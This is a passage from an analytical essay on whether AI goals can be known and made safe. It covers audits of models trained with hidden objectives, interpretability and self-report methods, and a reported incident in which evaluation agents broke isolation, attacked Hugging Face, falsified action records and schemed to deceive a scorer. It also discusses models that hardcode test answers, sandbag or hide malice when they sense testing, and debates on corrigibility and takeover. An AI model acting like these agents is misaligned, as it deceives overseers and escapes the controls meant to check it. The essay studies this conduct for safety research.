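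His deeper argument starts from the idea that everything is an arrangement of particles. Quantum effects aside, he says, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and physics may not have a well-defined end of time. A function that measured goodness would have to score more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) of possible arrangements. Most of them contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience to judge them by. Words such as "good", "beautiful" and "meaningful" come from preferences that evolution gave us, so a superintelligence might find no rigorous definition for them.

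Tegmark lists some quantities that physics probably can define:

- the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a certain organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- the computing capacity of the universe
- an AI's ability to predict the future
- the total amount of consciousness, if a theory that equates it with integrated information is right

He thinks we should not want an AI to maximise any of them. The last could favour ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

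The natural reply is that people keep their goals when their understanding of physics changes. People still wanted warm houses after scientists stopped thinking of heat as a fluid and explained it as the motion of molecules. Parents who learn that their children consist of quantum fields don't stop caring about them. De Blanc noted in 2011 that humans face ontological crises too, and proposed finding out how they resolve them.

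Such goals survive because a new theory of heat has to account for the same thermometer readings and frozen pipes as the old one, so something in it will usually correspond to temperature. *Natural Latents* makes this point formally. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and a new one explains how they interact, a goal defined in terms of a natural latent over those parts can still be expressed in the new one. A goal defined in terms of souls has no such guarantee, since nothing observable fixed what souls were.

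Tegmark's standard for a well-defined goal also seems too strict. A thermostat's target is clear even though it doesn't specify where each molecule should be, and a utility function can assign equal values to outcomes it doesn't distinguish. A thermostat can't do much with what its target leaves open, but a system powerful enough to rearrange matter on a large scale might find cases its designers never considered, such as something that fits their definition of a person but that no person would recognise as one. People have kept their goals through past changes in physical theory, but they have rarely had to apply their concepts that far from ordinary life, so their experience is only limited evidence about such a system.

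Another weakness of the reply is that it relies on how people respond to new theories. Someone who stops believing in souls may stay compassionate but stop going to church, or may find a new reason to do both. People reinterpret their goals by drawing on their other desires and on each other, and nobody can fully explain how. An AI with a single written goal might have nothing comparable to draw on.

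Tegmark adds that an AI might come to understand its goal and reject it. He too compares this to evolution, since people know what natural selection shaped them for and use contraceptives anyway. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because these people aren't abandoning a goal they once had. As Tegmark himself says, they are loyal to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. If an AI really had the goal its designers intended, understanding where that goal came from would give it no obvious reason to abandon it.

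## Finding a model's goals from its internals, its reasoning and its own reports

Even after stating a goal clearly, designers have to check whether their model is pursuing it. Behaviour alone can't show this, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. Researchers also look at the model's internal activity, the reasoning it writes before it acts and its answers to questions about itself. To test how reliable this evidence is, they give a model a goal and see whether investigators who don't know the goal can find it.

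### Audits of models with planted objectives

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this aim. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and their biases sometimes lead them to give high scores for features that don't make an answer better. Three of the four human teams that investigated the language model found its hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), whose *AuditBench* extends the method to 56 models.

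People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In AuditBench, the investigator is another language model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of each behaviour by instilling it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if a classifier judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour.

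With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It gives the model many fragments of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, which can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with an unplanned goal would resemble.

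Tools that read internal activity did less well than the best prompting tools, but they sometimes gave the investigator a useful lead. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which the model expressed when discussing specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy.

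An investigator can find evidence of what a model is doing without understanding it. Another model wrote the test answers into its programs and presented the programs as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A third model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. An investigator could likewise mistake evidence of an alien target for evidence of the most similar thing that already has a name.

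Every behaviour in AuditBench has a one-line English description. The method more or less requires one, because the researchers produced the training material by describing each behaviour to another model, and the classifier checks guesses against the description. "Exploit the biases of reward models" is also a short description. So none of these tests planted a target without a short description, like the traffic controller's family of evenings, and AuditBench could not mark an answer about such a target as correct.

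The audits measure how often an investigator that knows something is hidden, and has ten guesses, finds a target that people can state. This is useful because many dangerous goals would be easy to state. To test the harder case of a target that people cannot state, researchers could train a model to favour whatever a second, randomly wired network scores highly, then ask auditors to predict which of two new outputs the model would favour. An auditor could do well at this without being able to put the target into words.

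### Representations that a model can put into words

A model's internal states are lists of numbers, so researchers need a way to connect them with concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

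Let h be the list of numbers that the model holds at some middle layer, and let h_final be the list at the last layer, from which it works out its next word. The researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand prompts, and over the current and later positions in each. J describes how a small change at the middle layer usually affects the last one. They then apply it to the state they want to read:

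word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because a state might lead to the word "bridge" in one prompt only because of something else in that prompt. If the same kind of state makes "bridge" more likely across a thousand unrelated prompts, it is a better candidate for representing bridges.

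The words at the top of the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They include signs of strategy, such as "leverage", and signs that the model recognises a test, such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the representations of being tested, the models sometimes showed malicious tendencies they had otherwise concealed. The lens also revealed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

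In one experiment on preferences, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, using the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens readings. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases, so someone who read only those answers would have misjudged which outcome it preferred.

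The lens readings also seem to reflect what causes the model's behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested, without interrupting it, whether it would admit to having faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the fake as real), the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed 176 words related to ethics and reflection in its internal activity, the score rose to 0.22. The same suppression made no difference to the model without this training.

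Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for speech and deliberate reasoning, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. They call the set of such states the J-space. It contains only states that can be made by combining a few word directions. The limit is needed because the vocabulary has more words than each state has numbers, so combining enough word directions could reproduce almost any state.

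Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that a model doesn't need the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. When researchers stopped Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

A system that pursues a distant outcome through a long plan probably needs the kind of reasoning that depends on the J-space, so someone looking for a hidden goal should be able to see some of the plan there. But the visible part may consist of instrumental goals. The model could represent "sensors", "budget" and "delay" in words while something outside the J-space determined which final outcomes it favoured. The system that learned to play CoinRun had a separate part that assigned values to places without needing to name them.

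The basic lens also lists only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues have extensions that cover longer words and phrases, but a concept that people could express only by combining hundreds of words would still fall outside the J-space by definition. The lens might therefore show nothing clear for an alien target, or only a few loosely related words that an investigator would dismiss as noise. Researchers can train new words for a model's concepts, but they first need examples of each concept, and they have none for a target that nobody has noticed.

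### Inferring a motive from written reasoning

Investigators can also look for motives in a model's written reasoning. The largest case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

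OpenAI had set the agents tasks from a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers.

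METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The best evidence is that within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they didn't think this was enough. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but an agent that believed in it had little use for a list of flags and a good reason to find out how scoring worked. Many agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they believed there was no proper solution to steal.

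The agents' behaviour before the attack fits this explanation. METR believes that for more than a day, most of the activity on their message board went into three schemes for deceiving the scorer, and that the attack grew out of that work.

The agents' stated motives are weaker evidence. METR had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so the two explanations are hard to separate by counting. When it had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Even this division is uncertain, because an agent could want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer.

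METR's evidence also counts against two other explanations: that the agents misunderstood their instructions, and that every agent cared only about its own score. The agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and in the samples METR checked, none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and described this as altruistic. A researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but METR's investigation didn't cover training.

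None of this identifies a final goal. An agent that wanted a high score, one that wanted to finish its task and one that wanted to help its peers would all have had reason to learn how the scorer worked. METR's finding that the agents were trying to learn this is enough to explain why they attacked Hugging Face, but predicting what they would do without a scorer requires knowing which of these goals they had.

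The agents' reasoning was probably fairly candid. They put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. The analysis of that reasoning is less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents, do most of the reading. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail.

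Written reasoning could also hide a strange target without any deception. METR says the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The labelling model found "opportunistic exploration" in 44 of the 100. Curiosity about anything that might be useful is a sensible explanation, and nothing in the transcripts requires a stranger one. But an agent drawn towards something it had no word for might write much the same thing, and a reader with a list of familiar motives would label it the same way.

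This method works only while models write down the considerations that affect their choices. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

### What models report about themselves

The easiest way to find out a model's goals is to ask it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some encouraging results. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, and the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to choosing between lotteries. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to give randomly generated weights to the features of a choice. The models could then report those weights accurately without having seen their own choices.

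These abilities may be narrow. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights is enough to produce this kind of self-description, but that the internal representations behind it are specific to one domain. A model that can describe its preference for gambling may therefore be unable to describe its other aims.

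In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test that didn't rely on newly trained habits. They used 12 model configurations and nine sets of tests, which covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. One set measured how often, in each subject, a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean that the predictions are no guide to which situations produce more of the behaviour. They then asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

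| What the model could see | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Models' answers predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them. Other models' predictions about themselves were slightly better predictors of the tested model's behaviour, with an average correlation of +0.35. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of +0.53 with that of the tested model.

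Models can be poor at predicting their own behaviour even when they behave differently from one another. On some tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, yet the models couldn't predict their own behaviour well. On other tests, models behave so similarly that each has little to know about itself. For example, only about 4% of the reliable variation in which school and university subjects models found hard was specific to a model.

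The one clear effect of asking models about "you", rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower their estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. The largest models were no more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, although there may be an improvement too small to detect in this data. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it answer similar questions but also changed that behaviour, so its answers partly described how it behaved before the training.

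The two sets of results are compatible. Betley and Plunkett asked about a single trait that recent training had made prominent, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single internal state represents such a rate, so models answer from what they have learned about AI assistants in general. If so, self-reports are least useful for finding strange targets, because AI assistants in general don't have them.

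Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. Investigators can attach the same adapter to a new copy whose behaviour they don't know. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in that comparison. A later version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, about the same as the adapter.

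The adapter was also tested on models that one team had trained to underperform on purpose, in an exercise involving the UK's AI Security Institute. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, the models mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for other badly behaved models that weren't underperforming. That difference is a useful warning sign, but the models didn't correctly describe what they were doing.

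The adapter's high rate of false reports limits how much an investigator can rely on it. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that had none of the behaviours it was trained on, it often described those behaviours anyway. All its training examples paired a behaviour with an English description, so when attached to a model with an alien target, it might well report a familiar behaviour that the model doesn't have.

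Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had audited. The replica had learned 52 behaviours that all served its hidden objective. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but in 100 answers it never stated the objective itself, which was to get high scores from reward models. An investigator might have worked out that objective from the 16 behaviours, because people already have the concept of a reward model. If the traffic controller could report 16 of the evenings it favours, the engineers would still have to find out what those evenings have in common.

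## Whether opaque or inconsistent goals defeat Friendly AI proposals

If the engineers never find out what their controller's favoured evenings have in common, they may decide that nobody can build a Friendly AI. Two arguments lead to that conclusion.

1. Opacity: people can confirm that a system is friendly only if they understand its target. Some capable systems will have targets that nobody can understand, so nobody can confirm that they are friendly.
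2. Inconsistency: a Friendly AI needs a target that matches what people want. If the system can't hold consistent goals, designers have no target to install. If humanity has no consistent goals, they have nothing to match it to.

Some people take the second argument as a reason to despair of making AI safe. Others find it reassuring, because they expect a machine with muddled goals to be too confused to do much damage.

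### Vague goals and capable machines

Alexander Kruel, a critic of research on Friendly AI, made a reassuring argument to its defenders in a 2013 online debate, that goals and capabilities go together. A chess program can win because its programmers gave it an exact definition of winning. If its goal were logically incoherent, or too vague for it to tell success from failure, it couldn't choose useful steps or judge whether a change to its own code was an improvement. Kruel thought that "protect yourself" and "acquire resources" were vague in this way, more like "be better at mathematics than Terence Tao" than "win at chess". Programmers who instilled such drives would have solved a problem at least as hard as making the machine do what they wanted. He compared the machine people feared to a driverless car that never wrecks itself but runs over as many pedestrians as possible.

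A defender replied that nobody would have to program self-protection, because it follows from almost any goal that takes time to achieve. People can also play chess well without having checkmate as a final goal or having evolved to play chess. The defender added that Kruel had conflated the claim that a superintelligence is too hard to build with the claim that it would be safe if built.

The point about incoherence was harder to answer. Another participant imagined a machine with two goals, to have everything painted red and to have everything painted blue. Each goal makes sense, but it isn't clear what a machine with both would do. The defender said that a system's goals are simply the outcomes it tends to produce, and no outcome can be logically incoherent. The other participant replied that volcanoes and protons have goals by that definition. This is a good objection, because the defender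 avoided the problem by defining "goal" so broadly that it means almost nothing.

But the defender didn't need that definition. A machine with both aims might paint a city red on Mondays and blue on Tuesdays. It would never finish, but it would still use up all the paint and cover everybody's windows. Armies have likewise captured a town, abandoned it and captured it again, with many deaths each time. Kruel's argument applies to a machine so confused that it can't carry out any single task, but not to one that does each task well and is inconsistent only about what the tasks are for.

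### A machine that corrects itself

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the stories people tell about Friendly AI going wrong are themselves incoherent. In one story, a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, it rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Such a machine has to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet believe that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the jars. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy filled with smiley faces, asking how a machine could control the galaxy yet be unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

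Loosemore traces these stories to an assumed design that he calls Canonical Logical AI, which stores its knowledge as statements about the world, writes its goals in the same form and seeks to maximise expected utility. He says the storytellers also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine can't consider that its reasoning may have led it astray once it has reached a conclusion. Yet a machine this intelligent would know that some of its abstract concepts have no clear application, that its probabilities contain errors and that it cuts some searches short for lack of resources. Loosemore doesn't believe that a coherent system could know all this and still answer "I don't care" when its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error. He expects it to notice the contradiction and modify itself to become safe. In a forum version of the paper,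 *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claims only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

His critics replied that a machine can be humble about its beliefs without doubting its goals. Learning that its programmers meant something else will change what it pursues only if its goals already include following their intentions. Designers can't leave the finished superintelligence to sort this out, because it will correct itself towards those intentions only if they have built it with that goal.

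Designers could add a routine that checks the AI's plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might satisfy them most by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since a machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anyone. Both are right, but they are describing different machines. Loosemore's follows a rule that excludes certain actions, while Yudkowsky's tries to increase a quantity by any available means, including unwelcome ones.

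The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that recognising a mistake may not be enough to make an AI stop, since many of the agents carried on after writing that their actions were unintended. They were not superintelligent, and their assigned task was a form of hacking, so Loosemore's prediction about far more capable systems could still be true.

Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which large numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No single statement contains the goal. He pointed out that the roughly seven billion humans alive were all such systems, while no logical AI of comparable ability existed. This part of his paper has held up fairly well. Large language models are much closer to his swarm than to a list of logical statements, and they generally understand that "make people happy" doesn't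 mean putting them in jars.

In a later debate, Loosemore argued that a disaster would require a great many of these constraints to fail independently at once. Suppose a system has 1,001 constraints, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half are wrong is practically zero. But if the system learned all of them from ratings by people who enjoy flattery, one bias could shift hundreds of constraints together. A system can also take everything into account and still reach a terrible decision. A critic added that intelligent people, Loosemore's own examples of the design, have weighed many considerations and concluded that the state should sterilise those it judges unfit.

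### Complex motives

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He thinks that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what intelligence is. He says a paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or quarrelling about them online instead of trying to destroy the universe. He adds that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft.

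Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to have complicated preferences, but they think this makes it more dangerous. In a passage from their book that Carlsmith quotes, they argue that at least one preference in a huge mixture is likely to be open-ended. The AI could then always do slightly better by using more matter and energy, so nothing would ever satisfy the mixture as a whole. For example, a machine that loved writing poems about paperclips might want to write more of them than the computers on one planet allow.

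Carlsmith replies that having some reason to seize power is different from deciding to do it. Whether a system goes rogue depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is with its legitimate options, how averse it is to the methods required and how much it fears a failed attempt. The roommate might have liked a faster computer, but presumably not enough to rob a bank. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that a superintelligence could take over easily and with almost no risk, in which case even a weak desire for more power would be enough. So whether complex motives are dangerous depends on how strong they are relative to one another and what the system is able to do.

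Cegłowski's doubts about the engineering are more persuasive. He reads out Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition and asks, "How's that for a design document?" He compares the project to the failed attempt in the early twentieth century to give mathematics a complete logical foundation, and points out that people can't even build a secure webcam. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will write a correct formal description of human values, but they aren't reasons to worry less about AI. Engineers who can't secure a webcam will make mistakes in powerful AI systems too. If those systems are as erratic as the hot mess theory suggests, a power station that depends on one can still melt down.

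### Choosing a design instead of inspecting a mind

Yudkowsky answers the opacity argument by saying that designers of a Friendly AI would choose a design whose good effects they could show beforehand, rather than start with a finished mind and try to work out whether it was friendly. In "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", a chapter of the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, he describes the task as picking a powerful enough optimisation process and giving it an appropriate target. Engineers would use a rigorous theory to select a design and then build what they had calculated.

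The chapter cites Rice's theorem, which helps to show why the difference matters. In work published in 1953, Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has some non-trivial property, such as multiplying any two numbers it receives. Yet engineers routinely make chips that multiply, because they consider only designs whose behaviour they can work out. Similarly, designers could build a mind whose targets people can understand, even though there may be countless minds whose targets nobody could.

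Yudkowsky warned that designers could fail philosophically, by choosing the wrong target, or technically, by wrongly assuming that a system will work in untested conditions. He illustrated technical failure with a story about a neural network trained to recognise tanks in photographs. In the usual telling, all the photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. He noted that the story may be apocryphal.

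In a response printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen agreed with both warnings but compared them to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". Engineers begin with a platform that somebody else has built, as well as a target. They adapt the platform, test it and adapt it again, with no guarantee of the best result. Allen asked which platform a designer of Friendly AI should start from. The risks might be quite different depending on whether superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars or military robots, and whether it reasoned explicitly from the top down or relied on implicit processes from the bottom up.

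The platform turned out to be the trained network, which makes Allen's objection stronger. Developers choose a network's structure, data and training method, but they don't calculate the mechanism that results. Cegłowski noted in 2016 that such networks are fairly opaque after training. Soares, quoted in an earlier essay by Carlsmith, expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Nobody can treat such a system the way a chip designer treats a circuit, and audits reveal only some of the goals that researchers plant. So Yudkowsky's answer shows that opacity doesn't make Friendly AI impossible, but not that anyone can confirm that the systems companies now build are friendly.

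Testing and adapting, as Allen describes it, works if people survive the early failures. Aircraft makers learned a lot from crashes, but an AI that used its first opportunity to take control might leave nobody able to improve the next one. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to study how a system behaves when it has no real chance to go rogue, until they can forecast what it will do when it has one. He compares this to trusting an image classifier with new photographs of cats. People can have good evidence that it will get the next photograph right, even though altered pictures can fool it. He adds that the standard should be radically higher for a system that might destroy the world.

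### What each proposal needs

How much people need to know about a system's target also depends on what they want the system to do. Three proposals differ widely in how much of this knowledge they require.

| Proposal | What it needs from people | What it needs from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Wishes that would agree after reflection | Pursuit of exactly the right target, without later correction |
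| Value learning | Behaviour that shows what they want, and assumptions for interpreting it | Correct inferences about their goals, and a motive to act on them |
| Corrigible instruction-following | Instructions that rule out dangerous actions | Reliable refusal of those actions, even when they would help with its task |

Coherent extrapolated volition demands the most, because a powerful optimiser makes small mistakes in its target much worse. Suppose the machine scores each outcome by its true value plus an error. Among ordinary outcomes, true values run from −10 to 10 and errors from −1 to 1. An outcome worth 10 will score at least 9, so the highest-scoring outcome must be worth at least 8. If the machine then searches vastly more outcomes, including a few strange ones with an error of 1,000, its mistakes are no more common than before, but it is better at finding them. One of the strange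 outcomes will get the highest score, even if it is worth −10.

Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply between people. Someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who only wants to minimise suffering agree about nearly everything in daily life, but if each could rearrange the universe, one would fill it with bliss and the other might leave it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeated one perfect experience for ever, an outcome Yudkowsky thinks would destroy almost everything of value. Carlsmith calls the idea that people's wishes would converge if they thought about them for long enough a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

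Yudkowsky's proposal allows for disagreement, since the system is supposed to act on people's extrapolated wishes only where they agree. If humanity would agree on little except avoiding extinction, the system would prevent extinction and do little else. Inconsistent human values therefore limit what the system would do, but they don't make the proposal contradictory. They also make the system harder to build, because it has to distinguish real agreement from agreement that its extrapolation method has produced.

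The philosophers Robert James Boyles and Jeremiah Joaquin object to the extrapolation itself in a reply to an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom. They argue that programmers would have to specify infinitely many conditions under which people might have had different values, that nobody can say what the improved values would be, and that nothing obviously connects the imagined conditions with better values. The first objection is the weakest, since a general rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rules of addition do. The third is more serious, because a cruel person who learned more and thought faster might only become more efficient at being cruel. Yudkowsky's definition also includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, but this doesn't help with someone who has no wish to be kind.

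In value learning, the machine infers its target from what people do, so nobody has to write the target down. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a direct obstacle to this, and so is human inconsistency. When someone resolves to save money and then spends it, the machine has to infer whether the resolution or the purchase shows what they want. Its answer depends on the assumptions about human error its designers gave it.

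Some researchers hope to make up for designers' mistakes by building a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it, since their corrections are evidence of what they want. Carlsmith is sceptical, because the machine also has a reason to resolve its uncertainty in ways people wouldn't like, such as scanning their brains. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to accept correction, even if wrong assumptions from its designers had made it confident in the wrong answer.

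### Sovereign and corrigible AI

A successful system based on coherent extrapolated volition would be what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one whose goals people trust enough to let it pursue them without correction. Carlsmith accepts that people can't safely build one with current methods, and he doubts that they should want to. He thinks even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over the world, because power would help it do good, and people would just be lucky that it used that power well. He would rather build a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and accepts correction, although its goals may be imperfect.

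He argues that alien motives are less dangerous in a corrigible AI because its safety depends on how it judges actions, not on which distant future it prefers. For example, someone with a strict rule against lying rejects any action that is a lie, even if telling the truth now will predictably lead her to tell five lies later. She then chooses among the remaining actions for other reasons, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or find the most honest action.

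Suppose that one AI has the human concept of honesty and another has a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts match on every case in training but differ on some unusual ones. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to deceive people, the second may be safe too, as long as the concepts also match in the dangerous situations it will face. Two honest people might likewise disagree about some bizarre hypothetical case and both still be trustworthy.

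Carlsmith contrasts recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat will usually do for the first task, but the second pushes the concept to an extreme, where it may have little in common with the human one. He thinks refusing to go rogue is more like the first task. A corrigible AI doesn't have to search for the outcome its values rank highest, so it is less likely to end up with the one that has an error of 1,000 in the scores above.

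This also weakens the inconsistency argument. An AI that cares about not lying now, and will care tomorrow about not lying then, may not be pursuing any utility function that stays the same over time. Carlsmith regards such motives as part of what makes a corrigible AI safe. Someone who thinks all advanced systems must become coherent would see the inconsistency as a flaw that the system is likely to remove, but Carlsmith doubts that abstract coherence arguments can show this.

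But people will also want AIs to pursue ambitious results, such as making a lot of money over ten years. An AI that plans hard for such a result will search for any effective action that its prohibitions allow, and it will find some that the prohibitions should have excluded. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an AI that refused to lie might still mislead investors with carefully chosen true statements. So the search for errors that makes a sovereign AI dangerous can return as a search for gaps in the rules, which might include a gap between honesty and schmonesty.

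Making the prohibitions stronger helps only up to a point. An AI that gives too little weight to honesty will lie when the stakes are high, but one that gives it absolute priority may worry so much about the tiny chance that any statement could count as a lie that it does nothing useful. Carlsmith favours prohibitions with a large but limited weight, so somebody has to find the right weight. A prohibition on lying must also stop the AI from building another AI that lies for it. And a prohibition that worked under the AI's old picture of the world may stop working when that picture changes, as in de Blanc's ontological crises.

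According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than sovereign AI, but they expect it to fail as well. Current AIs may only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would encounter them constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. In those situations, an alien motive that had produced obedience in every test could produce different behaviour.

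Carlsmith thinks the change need not be so abrupt. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it extensively at its new level before trusting it with anything important. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the cases they check look the same to it as the cases they don't. Both ideas require developers to be patient and able to judge the work of a system that may be better at it than they are. He also complains that nobody has shown corrigibility to be fragile in the way that human values may be. There are arguments that a slightly wrong utility function leads to a worthless future, but he knows of no comparable argument that slightly wrong reasons for refusing lead to a takeover.

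That is a fair criticism of their case, but the lack of an argument for fragility isn't evidence of robustness, and Carlsmith doesn't treat it as such. He says that alien motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. They might also give an AI a reason to behave well during testing in order to gain power later. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and he hopes they will help find better methods. He calls relying on strange drives in a smarter-than-human AI "extremely dangerous" and wants developers to stop doing it as soon as they can.

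In 2025 he suggested that AIs that followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time could do a great deal of useful safety research. The Hugging Face attack makes that level of reliability look less adequate for agents than for chatbots. Restraint is unusually hard to expect during a hacking test, but a corrigible AI would have to show it in that sort of situation.

### Building in human-like social drives

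Another response to the fear of alien motives is to build an AI with more familiar ones. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns roughly like the human brain and whose programmers can write any reward function they like. Innate drives play a similar role in people, and lead some of them to be kind and honest. Byrnes asks which of these drives would be worth adapting for the AI.

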